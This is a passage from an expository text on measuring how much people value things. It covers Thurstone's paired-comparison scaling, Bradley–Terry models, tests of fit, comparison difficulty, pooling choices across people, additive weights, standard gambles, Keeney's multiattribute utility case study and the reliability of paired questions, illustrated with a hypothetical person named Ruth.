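The log-odds look much larger mainly because they are in a different unit. Tsukida and Gupta convert them to the unit of the normal distances by multiplying them by √3/π, or about 0.55. The Bradley–Terry distances are then slightly smaller than the normal distances for shares near 50 percent (0.44 instead of 0.50 at 69 percent) and slightly larger for shares near 100 percent (2.53 instead of 2.33 at 99 percent). The choice of model therefore rarely matters much, except for pairs where a person almost always chooses the same value.

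### Fitting scores to many pairs

With real data the distances hardly ever add up exactly, so the researcher looks for the scores that fit best overall. One method is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the distances implied by the scores and the distances calculated from the shares. When the data cover every pair, a value's score is simply its average distance from all the values, counting 0 for itself:

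- honesty: (0 + 0.50 + 1.48) / 3 = 0.66
- loyalty: (−0.50 + 0 + 0.99) / 3 = 0.16
- comfort: (−1.48 − 0.99 + 0) / 3 = −0.82

Adding 0.82 to each score puts comfort at 0, loyalty at 0.98 and honesty at 1.48.

Thurstone used the same arithmetic in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, where he measured how serious people think various offences are. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 pairs of 19 offences and told them to underline the more serious one in each pair, even if they had to guess. Because each offence's score depends on all of its comparisons, the scores can rank two offences differently from the direct comparison between them. For example, 56 percent of the students considered homicide more serious than rape, but rape got the higher score because of how the two compared with the other offences. Thurstone thought this discrepancy might just be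 due to unreliable data.

He put the zero at vagrancy, which the students judged least serious. The shares depend only on differences between scores, so the zero is arbitrary and doesn't mean the students thought vagrancy was harmless.

The unit is arbitrary too, and its size depends on how much Ruth's impressions vary. If her brother's vary half as much, the same gap in importance produces a distance twice as large for him. So even if all the assumptions hold, the result is an interval scale for Ruth alone.

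If someone chooses the same value every time a pair is repeated, the share of 100 percent corresponds to an infinite distance. This is common when there are few repetitions, as in Jacoby's survey. One remedy is to move half a choice from the chosen value to the other, but the distance then depends on how many times the researcher asked. Three out of three becomes 2.5 out of 3, a distance of 0.97, while twenty out of twenty becomes 19.5 out of 20, a distance of 1.96.

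Tsukida and Gupta prefer maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. It gives more weight to pairs with more choices and doesn't need to convert each share into a distance first. They say that comparisons with other values keep the scores finite. This is true if honesty always beats loyalty but sometimes loses to another value. But if honesty always beats every other value, raising its score always makes the choices more probable, so there is no best finite score. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes the same problem for a sports team with one-sided results. Tsukida and Gupta also describe a way to avoid it, which is to assume in advance that extreme scores are unlikely. The size of the largest gaps then depends partly on that assumption.

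### Checking the fit

Thurstone checked his scale by comparing the percentages it implied with the students' actual answers. For example, he predicted that 83 percent of the students would consider seduction more serious than forgery, and 82 percent did. Most of his errors seem to have been small, though some were as large as 8 or 9 percentage points. But he was testing the scale against the same answers he had used to build it.

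A goodness-of-fit check can be far too easy to pass. In the documentation for a Thurstone scaling program, Revelle fits the model to 100 random orders and gets a nearly perfect score. This is probably because, when people answer at random, the share choosing one option over the other is close to 50 percent for nearly every pair, so a model that predicts 50 percent for every pair makes only tiny errors. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared shares, so it comes out close to 1 even though the answers reflect no preferences.

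A better check is to fit the scores to some of the choices and use them to predict the rest. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used held-out choices to compare a single Bradley–Terry scale with a mixture of several, though the choices came from language models rather than people. A researcher could hold out some repetitions of every pair, but holding out whole pairs is a harder test because the scores must then predict comparisons that were not used to fit them. For Ruth, we could fit the scores using only her choices between honesty and loyalty and between loyalty and comfort. Case V then predicts that she will pick honesty over comfort 93.2 percent of the time, and the actual figure is 93 percent. Ten values give 45 pairs but only nine independent gaps, so such predictions have many more chances to fail.

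### Does a more consistent choice mean a larger difference?

All these distances rest on the assumption that the more consistently Ruth picks one value over another, the further apart the two values are. But she might also be consistent because the comparison is easy.

Thurstone recognized part of the problem in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, where he imagined three handwriting samples whose quality people judge with increasing disagreement. Suppose the judgments have standard deviations of 1 for sample A, 1.5 for B and 2.25 for C, and that B lies 1 unit above A while C lies 1.5 units above B. Under the full law with uncorrelated variations, 71 percent of judges prefer B to A, and the same percentage prefer C to B. Case V, which assumes equal standard deviations, would therefore make the two gaps equal, although the second is 1.5 times as large as the first.

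His data on offences show that unequal spreads can matter in practice. Seduction scored 2.27 and forgery 1.56, which with equal spreads would imply that 76 percent of students consider seduction more serious. When he estimated a separate spread for each offence, the prediction was 83 percent, much closer to the actual 82. Some improvement was to be expected, since he estimated the spreads from the same answers. His later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, describes a criterion for deciding whether a set of data requires unequal spreads.

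Separate spreads help when one alternative is hard to judge whatever it is compared with. But sometimes the difficulty lies in a particular pair. A person choosing between two laptops that differ only in colour has an easier task than one choosing between different brands, speeds and operating systems, as Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out. Si describes models in which

P(1 over 2) = F[(u₁ − u₂) / c₁₂],

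where u is how much the person values each alternative, c₁₂ is how hard the two are to compare, and F is a rising curve such as Φ. A share near 50 percent can then mean that the alternatives are close in value or that the comparison is hard.

More than one explanation of this kind fits Ruth's choices. Perhaps she has often given up comfort for a friend but rarely had to choose between honesty and loyalty, so she finds that choice harder. The table assumes that her three values are equally spaced and that the pairs differ in difficulty.

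| Pair | Difference in value | Difficulty | Difference ÷ difficulty | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over loyalty | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Loyalty over comfort | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Honesty over comfort | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 93% |

These are the same percentages as before. Case V fits them almost perfectly, but it makes one gap twice as wide as the other when the gaps in this example are equal. More repetitions wouldn't reveal the error, and neither would testing the model on held-out choices, because both accounts predict the same choices.

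A different pattern of choices could have ruled out Case V. If all comparisons are equally easy, as Case V assumes, the share for honesty over comfort should be at least as high as the larger of the other two shares, because honesty and comfort are at least as far apart as either of the other pairs. Ruth's choices meet this condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, since 93 percent is more than 84. Shares of 90, 90 and 60 percent would fail it, and Si notes that a single person could produce this pattern if they found the last pair much harder to compare. Ruth's result is only weak evidence that her comparisons are equally easy, although a failure would have been good evidence that they were not.

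Experiments suggest that differences in difficulty are real and fairly large. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give an example with phone plans:

- Plan A costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan B costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan C costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte.

Someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month would save $11.30 by choosing either B or C over A. They can see almost at once that B is better than A, but comparing C with A takes some arithmetic. On this account, comparisons become harder when the options involve larger trade-offs between advantages and disadvantages.

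Shubatt and Yang tested this with goods whose values the experimenters had set, with lotteries, and with payments at different times. People were 15 percentage points more likely to answer a repeated problem inconsistently when it involved the most difficult trade-offs than when it involved the easiest. Neither closeness in value nor differences between people fully explained this. The effect may differ in size for values such as honesty and loyalty, but there is little reason to expect all comparisons between them to be equally easy. People also took longer over difficult trade-offs and felt less certain about them. Slow or uncertain answers might help researchers spot hard pairs, although people may also hesitate when two values are about equally important to them.

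### One person's choices and many people's choices

So far the percentages have come from one person answering repeatedly. In practice researchers usually ask many people once each and treat the share of people who choose an option as if it were the share of times one person chose it. Thurstone did this with his offences and called it a weak point in his argument. He thought it safe to assume that a group's impressions are normally distributed, provided the group isn't "split in some curious way".

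People in a group often disagree about which value they prefer. Si points out that a 60 percent share for A over B could mean that everyone picks A 60 percent of the time, or that 60 percent of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. If 69 percent of people always choose honesty over loyalty and the rest always choose loyalty, the distance calculated from their pooled choices is 0.5, but that isn't the distance for anyone in the group.

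Si reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. 84 percent chose KitKat over M&M's, 58 percent chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61 percent chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. Under Case V, the first two figures imply that about 88 percent would choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 41.8 percent violated strong stochastic transitivity. Some of these violations may be due to chance, since each percentage comes from only 31 answers. Someone who treated the group as a single person might conclude that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare.

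But the shares could also come from people who never waver:

| Order of preference | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si found that differences between people were enough to explain the choices in every set of three, four or five snacks. That alone doesn't show that people differed in this way, but the same people had also said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a reference chocolate bar. Of the 31 people, 26 gave the same answer all ten times for Fruit Snacks and also for M&M's. Nine of those 26 always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always preferred M&M's to the bar and the bar to Fruit Snacks. For these two snacks, at least, most of the variation was between people.

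A pooled distance therefore measures agreement at least as much as importance. If everyone in a group consistently puts honesty slightly above loyalty, the share choosing honesty is 100 percent and the distance is infinite. If half the group puts honesty far above loyalty and the other half puts it far below, the distance is zero. Pooled distances can still predict how a similar group will split over a choice, but Ruth's distances can only come from her own repeated choices.

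Collecting those choices is hard. If Ruth picks honesty over loyalty in 69 of 100 choices, the usual margin of error still puts the distance between about 0.25 and 0.78. A hundred choices for every pair of Schwartz's ten values would mean 4,500 questions. She would also have to decide afresh each time. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, her hundred answers contain no more information than one, and the method will give a very large distance even if her preference is slight.

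## Can a single person's trade-offs supply the numbers?

Many people who wouldn't answer the same question a hundred times will answer a harder one once. A researcher can ask Ruth whether she would take honesty alone over several other values together, how much comfort she would give up for a given gain in security, or how big a risk she would run to get everything she wants. One such answer can reveal more about the sizes of the gaps between her values than a plain choice between two of them, but the researcher has to assume something about how values combine or how people treat risk.

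### One value against several

*An Approximate Measure of Value* (Churchman and Ackoff, 1954) presents a method that uses the choices decision-makers make, or say they would make, to estimate numerically how important each outcome is. To find the best course of action, they also need numbers for how well each course of action achieves each outcome.

Suppose Ruth is looking for a job, and she cares about four features:

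- honesty: she would never have to mislead customers
- loyalty: she would stay with her old team
- security: she would have a permanent contract
- comfort: she would have a short commute

She ranks them in that order, gives honesty 1.0, and initially guesses 0.7 for loyalty, 0.4 for security and 0.2 for comfort. The researcher then tests these guesses against her choices.

He first asks her to choose between a job that has only the honesty feature and a job that has the other three. She picks the honest job. Her guesses imply the opposite choice, because the other three add up to 1.3, so she lowers them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. (If she had picked the other job, her guesses would have stood, and he would have gone on to compare honesty with loyalty and security only.)

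Next he asks her to choose between a job with only the loyalty feature and a job with security and comfort. She picks the second. Her numbers are wrong again, since security (0.3) and comfort (0.1) add up to less than loyalty (0.5). She lowers loyalty to 0.45 and raises comfort to 0.2. Security and comfort now add up to 0.5, more than loyalty's 0.45, and the three lower features add up to 0.95, still less than honesty's 1.0.

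| | Honesty | Loyalty | Security | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After she picks honesty over the other three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After she picks security and comfort over loyalty | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Many other sets of numbers would pass the same tests. For instance, with 1.0, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, honesty would be five times as important as loyalty, instead of a little over twice. Ruth's choices only rule out some sets, and which of the remaining sets she ends up with depends on her first guess and how she revised it. With more features, there would be more sums to test and a narrower range of numbers that pass.

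Still, her choices show that honesty is more than twice as important to her as loyalty, which her ranking could not show. Security and comfort together outweigh loyalty, so loyalty, security and comfort together are more than twice as important as loyalty alone, and honesty outweighs all three combined. This holds whatever numbers she started with, as long as the importance of several features together is the sum of their separate importances.

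*Utility Measurement in Public Health Decision Making* describes a real use of the method, in which researchers measured how important various objectives were to decision-makers in a large public health agency and put the results into a model for allocating a federal grant. They then compared the model's solution with the one the agency had already chosen. The paper interprets the comparison as some support for the idea that the agency's members chose as if they were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But since the agency had already decided, its members may have given answers that justified the decision.

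### When values don't add up

Additivity, the assumption that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, can easily fail. A short commute is worth much more to Ruth in a permanent job, where she would enjoy it for years, than in a three-month one. Suppose a permanent contract alone is worth 0.3 to her and a short commute alone is worth 0.1, but the two together are worth 0.5. If loyalty is worth 0.45, she will choose the contract and the commute over her old team, just as she did above. A researcher who assumes additivity will then wrongly conclude that the commute alone must be worth more than 0.1, when the extra value comes from having both.

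Bundles can also be worth less than the sum of their parts. A large redundancy payment adds little to Ruth's security if she has a permanent contract, although she would want it badly if her contract were only temporary.

The researcher can look for such cases by changing one feature and checking whether Ruth's other trade-offs stay the same. He might ask how much pay she would give up for a short commute, first in a permanent job and then in a temporary one. If her answers differ a lot, he could describe the features differently (perhaps as total hours saved) or use a formula in which the value of one feature depends on another.

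### Finding a zero

Researchers can also use additivity to find a real zero for scales built from choice frequencies. Thurstone and his colleague Lyle Jones looked for one by having people choose between single objects and pairs of objects. Thurstone explains in *The Measurement of Value* that they asked several hundred people about birthday presents, including whether they would rather receive gifts A and B together or gift C.

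Let x be an alternative's score on the original scale, and let z be the score that receiving nothing would have. The true worth of gift A is then its distance from nothing, x_A − z. If worths add,

x_AB − z = (x_A − z) + (x_B − z), so z = x_A + x_B − x_AB.

Suppose a scarf scores 0, a book scores 1 and the two together score 1.5. Then z = 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the scarf is worth 0.5 and the book 1.5. Because these values don't depend on an arbitrary zero, as the original scores did, we can now say that the book is worth three times as much as the scarf.

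Each further pair of gifts gives another estimate of z. Agreement between the estimates is evidence for additivity, while wide disagreement means that additivity has failed somewhere. Even a small failure can change the ratios a lot. If people care a little less about the book once they have the scarf, and the pair scores 1.2 instead of 1.5, z becomes −0.2 and the book seems to be worth six times as much as the scarf. Thurstone thought that such diminishing returns would probably not be noticeable with four or five different gifts, and later reported that the experiment had located the zero and demonstrated that subjective values are additive. Additivity seems plausible for a few unrelated presents, but that is little reason to expect it of honesty, loyalty and security, which often bear on the same decision.

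A real zero also makes negative values possible. Kneppreth, Gustafson and colleagues (1974), in *Techniques for the Assessment of Worth*, a review for the US Army, describe an experiment by the psychologist Harold Gulliksen in which people chose between five meats and between pairs of them, assuming they would eat both meats in a pair. Adding steak to another meat raised its score, but adding pork lowered it. Pork and beef together, for example, scored lower than beef alone. The reviewers take this as a sign that pork had negative worth. But someone who likes pork may not want it with beef, in which case the result would show a failure of additivity rather than negative worth.

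It's also harder to say what "nothing" means for a value than for a gift. A job with no honesty could be one where honesty never comes up or one where Ruth has to lie every day, and how many times more important honesty is than comfort depends on which she has in mind.

### Choices involving risk

Lotteries can locate a zero without our having to add gifts together. Shuford, Jones and Bock, in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, used choices between lotteries to estimate the value of four birthday gifts compared with receiving nothing. For example, suppose Ruth finds a 20 percent chance of a watch exactly as attractive as a 60 percent chance of a scarf, and she gets nothing if she loses. If she weighs each prize by its probability, the watch must be worth three times as much to her as the scarf.

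The standard gamble uses the same idea to put any number of outcomes on one scale. The researcher gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. He then offers Ruth a choice between some outcome in the middle for certain and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. He varies p until she finds the two equally good. If she follows expected utility theory, then

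utility of the sure outcome = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Suppose she must choose between a job that offers only one of her four features, staying with her old team, and a gamble between a job with all four and a job with none. If 40 percent is the lowest chance of the best job at which she would accept the gamble, then staying with her team has a utility of 0.4, on a scale where the worst job is 0 and the best is 1. Her utility can be placed on this interval scale with one question, even if her answers are always consistent.

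However, her answer also depends on how she feels about risk. If she dreads ending up with the worst job, she might insist on a 70 percent chance of the best one, and the number for her team would rise to 0.7 even though she cares about her team no more than before. The numbers for her other sure outcomes would rise as well. This is a problem for someone who wants to know how much her values matter to her, but not for someone who wants to predict which gambles she will take, because her attitude to risk is part of what they want to know.

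One way to check the values inferred from gambles is to compare them with direct estimates, where people say how much each outcome is worth to them. Kneppreth and colleagues report two such comparisons. In a study by Beach, direct estimates correctly predicted about 94 percent of choices between bets. But about two-thirds of the participants had broken the rules of expected utility theory when they answered the gamble questions, and Beach had to drop them. Among the rest, only about half showed a statistically significant correlation between the two methods. Fischer, however, found high correlations. The reviewers conclude that the two methods may give comparable results. That seems optimistic given Beach's results, in which only about one participant in six both followed the rules and showed a significant correlation.

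### One executive and ten objectives

Keeney's *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) describes in unusual detail how such numbers are produced. It concerns Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consultancies whose stated purpose was to help its employees achieve their personal, professional and financial goals. A company committee had already weighted twelve objectives, but without considering how much each one could vary. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the consultancies, reduced the list to ten and measured Nair's own preferences about the company's goals rather than his private goals.

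They began with retained earnings, the profit the company keeps, which could range from 0 to 8 percent of its fees. For each of various gambles, Nair said which guaranteed level would be as good to him.

| Sure level of retained earnings | An even chance of these is equally good | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 0% or 2% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0% or 8% | 0.50 |
| 4% | 2% or 8% | 0.75 |
| 5.5% | 4% or 8% | 0.875 |

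The utilities follow from setting 0 percent at 0 and 8 percent at 1. Nair found 2 percent as good as an even chance of 0 or 8 percent, so its utility is 0.5. He found 4 percent as good as an even chance of 2 or 8 percent, so its utility is 0.75. As a check, he also compared 4 percent with a 75 percent chance of 8 percent and a 25 percent chance of 0 percent. He found them equally good, which again gives 4 percent a utility of 0.75.

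By these numbers, the first 2 percent of retained earnings was worth as much as the next 6. Perhaps the company needed the first 2 percent that badly, or perhaps Nair mainly wanted to avoid the risk of having nothing. His answers about the gambles fit either explanation. Keeney might have learned more by also using bisection, a method without gambles that Kneppreth and colleagues describe, and asking Nair which level would be halfway in satisfaction between 0 and 8 percent. An answer of 2 percent would have suggested that his attitude to risk made no difference, and an answer of 4 percent that it explained everything. But people may find it hard to say what "halfway in satisfaction" means, and Kneppreth and colleagues warn that many are uncomfortable giving numbers for their feelings.

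Keeney asked Nair about trade-offs to compare objectives. For example, he asked what level of retained earnings, combined with the worst retirement plan, would be as good as the best retirement plan with no retained earnings. Nair said 3 percent. That level had a utility of 0.66 on his curve, so the full range of the retirement plan counted 0.66 times as much as the full range of retained earnings.

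In the hardest question, Nair chose between a certain outcome, with retained earnings at their best and the other nine objectives at their worst, and a gamble that would put all ten at their best or all ten at their worst. He found the two options equally good when the gamble had a 67 percent chance of the best outcome. Retained earnings alone therefore got 0.67, and the retirement plan alone got 0.66 × 0.67, or 0.44.

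These two numbers already rule out additivity. They add up to 1.11, but having all ten objectives at their best is worth only 1. The ten numbers together came to 4.505. Keeney therefore used a formula that multiplies instead of adding:

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁) × (1 + kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + kk₁₀u₁₀).

Here u is the overall utility, each uᵢ is the utility of one objective on its own scale from 0 to 1, each kᵢ is that objective's number (such as 0.67), and k makes the overall utility equal 1 when every objective is at its best. With numbers as large as Nair's, k is very close to −1. Each improvement then closes part of the remaining gap between the overall utility and 1. Retained earnings at their best bring the overall utility to 0.67, leaving a gap of 0.33. The retirement plan at its best closes 44 percent of that gap, raising the overall utility to about 0.82.

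The company's planning committee explained this by saying that if the company keeps enough of its profit, it can spend the money on its other objectives later. For the same reason, the numbers depended on the period they covered. When the figures described a single year, Nair wanted a 75 percent chance of the best outcome before he would give up the certain retained earnings. He wanted only 67 percent when they described a three-year average, because the company would have to live with its weaknesses for longer before it could spend the money on them.

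Some of Nair's preferences changed as he answered. The company had earlier set its ideal level of training at an average of 2.25, on a scale that gives a bachelor's degree 1, a master's degree 2 and a doctorate 3. Nair then realized that if a quarter of the professional staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need a doctorate, so he lowered the ideal to 2.1. His new answer was probably better, but the change suggests that he was working out some of his preferences during the interview rather than reporting them.

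Nair later repeated the procedure with the other committee members, and they agreed on a single set of numbers after minor changes. They used the numbers to clarify their disagreements, without intending to follow the numbers blindly. This is a less demanding use than letting a formula decide.

### Asking for ratios

It would be much quicker to ask people directly how many times more important one value is than another. *240 questions for your utility function* proposes this for sixteen values, including health, pleasure, friendship and justice. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, each with two invented stories. In one story the person gains the first value at the expense of the second, and in the other the reverse, to reduce the influence of either story's framing. If the answers were perfectly consistent, fifteen ratios could determine all the others, so the remaining 105 pairs can serve as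 checks.

In one story, an Olympic athlete can take up to 100 milligrams a day of a supplement that improves health but reduces self-expression. According to *240 questions for your utility function*, a dose of 50 milligrams means the person values the two equally. But the dose also depends on how the value of each further gain or loss changes as the dose rises. If every milligram brought the same gain in health and the same loss of self-expression, and each further gain or loss mattered as much as the one before, someone who valued health only slightly more should take the full 100 milligrams. People choose a dose in between when each extra bit of health is worth less than the one before, or when each further loss of self-expression hurts more.

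Six researchers from the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, compared the value of fifteen research documents without using any stories. An app showed them two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable the first was as the second. It chose the pairs with a sorting procedure that prevented circular rankings. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task.

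The researchers put the documents in fairly similar orders, but their numbers differed enormously. For one, the most valuable document was worth about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable, and for another, about four trillion times as much.

Their individual answers were often inconsistent too. One researcher judged document M twice as valuable as L, L a hundred times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. These answers make M 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. The discrepancy is less serious than it looks, because errors in ratios multiply. If each of the four answers were off by a factor of two, in the least fortunate directions, the results could differ by a factor of up to 16, and here they differ by a factor of about 12. But in another case, the ratio between two documents' values was 10 by one set of comparisons and 50,000 by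 another, which would take much larger errors to explain.

In the exercise, each document's number was the geometric mean of the results from the different routes. If the only routes from M to J had given 400 and 33, the result would have been about 115, which is far from both of the researcher's answers. Averaging like this makes sense if he had a stable opinion and reported it with random errors, but less sense if he had no definite opinion about how much more valuable M was.

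The task was also harder than comparing honesty with comfort, because the value of a research document depends on facts such as how many people read it and what they did as a result. Some participants were unsure whether "value" meant a document's total effect or only its effect beyond what would have happened anyway. Some of the disagreement was therefore probably about facts or the meaning of the question rather than what matters.

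## How does the placing of the alternatives affect reliability?

The researchers who compared documents gave inconsistent answers partly because some of them weren't sure what they were comparing. Better wording would have helped with that, but not with choosing between two documents of nearly equal value, which is hard to do consistently however clear the question is. Both problems concern placement, meaning where an alternative lies on the scale of importance and how precisely its description specifies that position.

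### The distance between the alternatives

Researchers can use Thurstone's law to turn shares of choices into distances, and also to predict from a distance how reliable the answers will be. Let p be the probability that Ruth picks the value that typically matters more to her. Under Case V, p = Φ(distance). The probability that she gives the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)², because she can pick the higher value both times or the lower value both times. If she answers three times, the majority answer is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

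| Distance | Picks the higher value | Same answer twice | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 52% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% | 77% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% | 93% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 99.8% |

When two values are 0.25 units apart, Ruth repeats her answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone tossing a coin. This doesn't mean she was careless, because with the same care she would repeat her answer 96 percent of the time for values 2 units apart. Reliability therefore depends on the pairs in a test as well as the person taking it, and a designer could raise it just by replacing close pairs with easy ones, such as honesty against wealth.

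Asking Ruth three times helps a lot at a distance of 1 but very little at 0.25. For the majority of her answers to be right 95 percent of the time, she would have to answer about 67 times at 0.25, but only five times at 1. These figures assume that she decides afresh each time.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how far apart people's political values are. In Jacoby's 2006 survey, each person compared ten pairs of values three times. Someone answering at random would give the same answer all three times for an average of 2.5 pairs, but the most common number was six. If a person's five values were evenly spaced, half a unit apart, and their errors were independent, we would expect 5.8. That person would pick the more important of two neighbouring values only 69 percent of the time. Real values needn't be evenly spaced, though, and people were more consistent in a 2005 survey with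 the same format and similar values, where 13 percent were fully consistent on all ten pairs, compared with nobody in 2006.

### How exactly the description fixes a position

In Thurstone's full law, Ruth's choices depend on the distance between two values divided by the combined spread of her impressions. Doubling both spreads halves this effective distance, as long as the correlation between the two impressions stays the same. If the effective distance between freedom and security falls from 1 to 0.5, Ruth picks freedom 69 percent of the time instead of 84, and gives the same answer twice 57 percent of the time instead of 73. Her typical levels of concern for freedom and security haven't changed, but a researcher who keeps the old unit will conclude that the two values are closer together.

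A vague description can increase the spread in this way. Suppose the question is "Which is more important to you, freedom or security?" On Monday, Ruth thinks of the freedom to criticise her employer in public, and on Thursday she thinks of the freedom to drive as fast as she likes. Security could mean a good lock, a pension or an army. The question also leaves the amounts open. She might imagine giving up all her freedom for a slightly better lock, or putting up with a short queue at the airport to prevent a bombing.

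Definitions solve part of the problem. Jacoby told people that freedom meant the widest possible liberty for everyone to act and think as they consider most appropriate, and that economic security meant a steady job, a decent income and a reasonable standard of living for everyone. These definitions stop people from taking security to mean locks or armies, but they don't settle how much of one value people would have to give up for the other. Anyone who took them literally was comparing as much freedom as possible with only a decent income. Freedom was the most popular value in the survey, and its generous definition may have helped a little.

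A researcher can go further and describe a definite trade-off:

*Your town can put cameras that recognise faces on every street. The police could look up where anyone had been during the past month. Burglaries would fall from 200 a year to 140. Would you vote for the cameras?*

Ruth will now imagine roughly the same situation each time, so her answers should vary less. But they are answers about cameras and burglaries, so they depend on whether she trusts the police, whether burglars have ever broken into her home and whether she believes the figures. She could reject the cameras and still support bag searches at airports. To learn how she weighs freedom against security in general, the researcher must ask about many such trade-offs from different parts of life and decide how much each should count. With the vague question, Ruth does this averaging in her head, and nobody knows which situations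 she included. Still, a value is supposed to apply across situations, which is a reason to ask about it in general terms.

Vague questions can also get very consistent answers. If the word "freedom" always makes Ruth think of free speech, or if she has a stock reply ready, she will answer the same way every time. This is a problem of validity, because the researcher doesn't know which question she answered. Her brother may be just as consistent while thinking of something else. Repeating the question won't reveal the difference, but asking people what they had in mind might.

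### How Thurstone's scales discarded statements

Thurstone had a similar problem when he measured attitudes through statements that people could accept or reject. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, he first requires a single variable that people can have more or less of. For the prohibition of alcohol, this could be how far a person thinks the law should restrict the freedom to drink. The opinion that prohibition has increased smoking doesn't belong on that scale, since a supporter and an opponent of prohibition could both hold it. Thurstone wanted an objective test for removing unsuitable statements, so that researchers wouldn't rely on their own opinion alone.

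*The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* describes the whole process of building Hinckley's scale of attitudes to the social position of Black Americans. He collected 230 statements from books, students and professors, then removed those he suspected of containing irrelevant elements, which left 150. Thurstone, a colleague and two graduate students marked the ones they found ambiguous or irrelevant, and removing these left 114 after a year of work.

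Next, student judges sorted the 114 statements into eleven piles, according to how high or low a social position each statement gave Black people. A statement's position on the scale was the median of the judges' placements. Its ambiguity was the quartile deviation, which is half the width of the range that contains the middle half of the placements. The quartile deviation is 0.5 if that range runs from 7 to 8, and 2.5 if it runs from 4 to 9. A statement with a quartile deviation of 2.5 is a poor marker for any position, even if its median falls in a gap in the scale. Hinckley chose 32 statements for the final scale.

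Hinckley mainly wanted to know whether the judges' own attitudes affected where they placed the statements. The positions from white students who were hostile to Black people had a correlation of 0.98 with those from sympathetic white students, and 0.935 with those from Black students. A correlation would stay high even if one group placed every statement a whole pile higher, so he also compared the averages for the two white groups. The hostile students judged the statements to be more favourable to Black people, but only by about a quarter of a pile.

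However, Hinckley had excluded every judge who put 30 or more statements in one pile, because he assumed they were careless. This bunching was especially noticeable among the Black judges. Someone with strong feelings may sincerely find 30 statements equally insulting, so by excluding these judges Hinckley may have removed much of the evidence for the influence he was looking for.

A similar sorting task could help to describe values more exactly. Judges could probably agree that "I never lie, even to spare someone's feelings" expresses a stricter commitment to honesty than "I try not to lie about important things", but they couldn't determine how important either commitment is to Ruth. Discarding the statements they disagree about would also limit the test to the uncontroversial part of honesty. For example, the test might exclude "I tell people exactly what I think of them", which some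 people may consider honest and others just rude.

### Reliable answers and informative answers

Suppose the designer has described all the alternatives well and must now decide which ones to pair. Ruth answers questions about distant pairs reliably, but the designer learns little from her answers about how far apart the values are. If two values are 3 units apart, there is a 97 percent chance that she will pick the higher one in all 20 choices. If they are 2 units apart, the chance is still 63 percent, so the designer can't tell from a perfect score which distance is right. A one-unit difference in distance is much easier to detect when the pairs are close. She would pick the higher value about 12 times out of 20 at a distance of 0.25, and about 18 times at 1.25.

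To estimate a distance to within 0.25 either way with 95 percent confidence, the researcher needs about 100 choices if the true distance is 0.25, 140 if it is 1, 470 if it is 2 and 4,200 if it is 3. When the true distance is 0.25, the error can be as large as the distance itself, so even 100 choices may leave the order of the two values in doubt. Pairs about 1.5 units apart give the smallest error as a percentage of the distance. At that distance, Ruth picks the higher value about 93 percent of the time, so her preference is clear but there is still some inconsistency to measure.

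If Ruth were perfectly consistent, her choices between pairs would reveal only the order of her values, and counting the places between two values doesn't show how far apart they are. As Thurstone points out in *The Measurement of Opinion*, that count changes whenever someone inserts or removes statements between them. If the researcher adds kindness to the list and Ruth ranks it between honesty and loyalty, those two are now two places apart instead of one, although nothing about them has changed.

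An intermediate alternative can still be useful when there is some inconsistency. If two values are 3 units apart and a third lies halfway between them, the researcher can measure the two shorter distances and add them. About 460 choices for each shorter distance would give the same precision as 4,200 choices between the two outer values. This works only if the shorter distances sum to the full distance, which requires the pairs to be about equally easy to compare.

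### Graded levels and matched severity

The designer can create intermediate alternatives by varying how much of something is at stake. For example, the question about the cameras could come in five versions, with different numbers of burglaries prevented. Suppose Ruth answers each version many times, with these results:

| Burglaries prevented per year | Share of votes for the cameras | Distance in favour of the cameras |
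|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | −2 |
| 40 | 16% | −1 |
| 60 | 50% | 0 |
| 80 | 84% | 1 |
| 100 | 98% | 2 |

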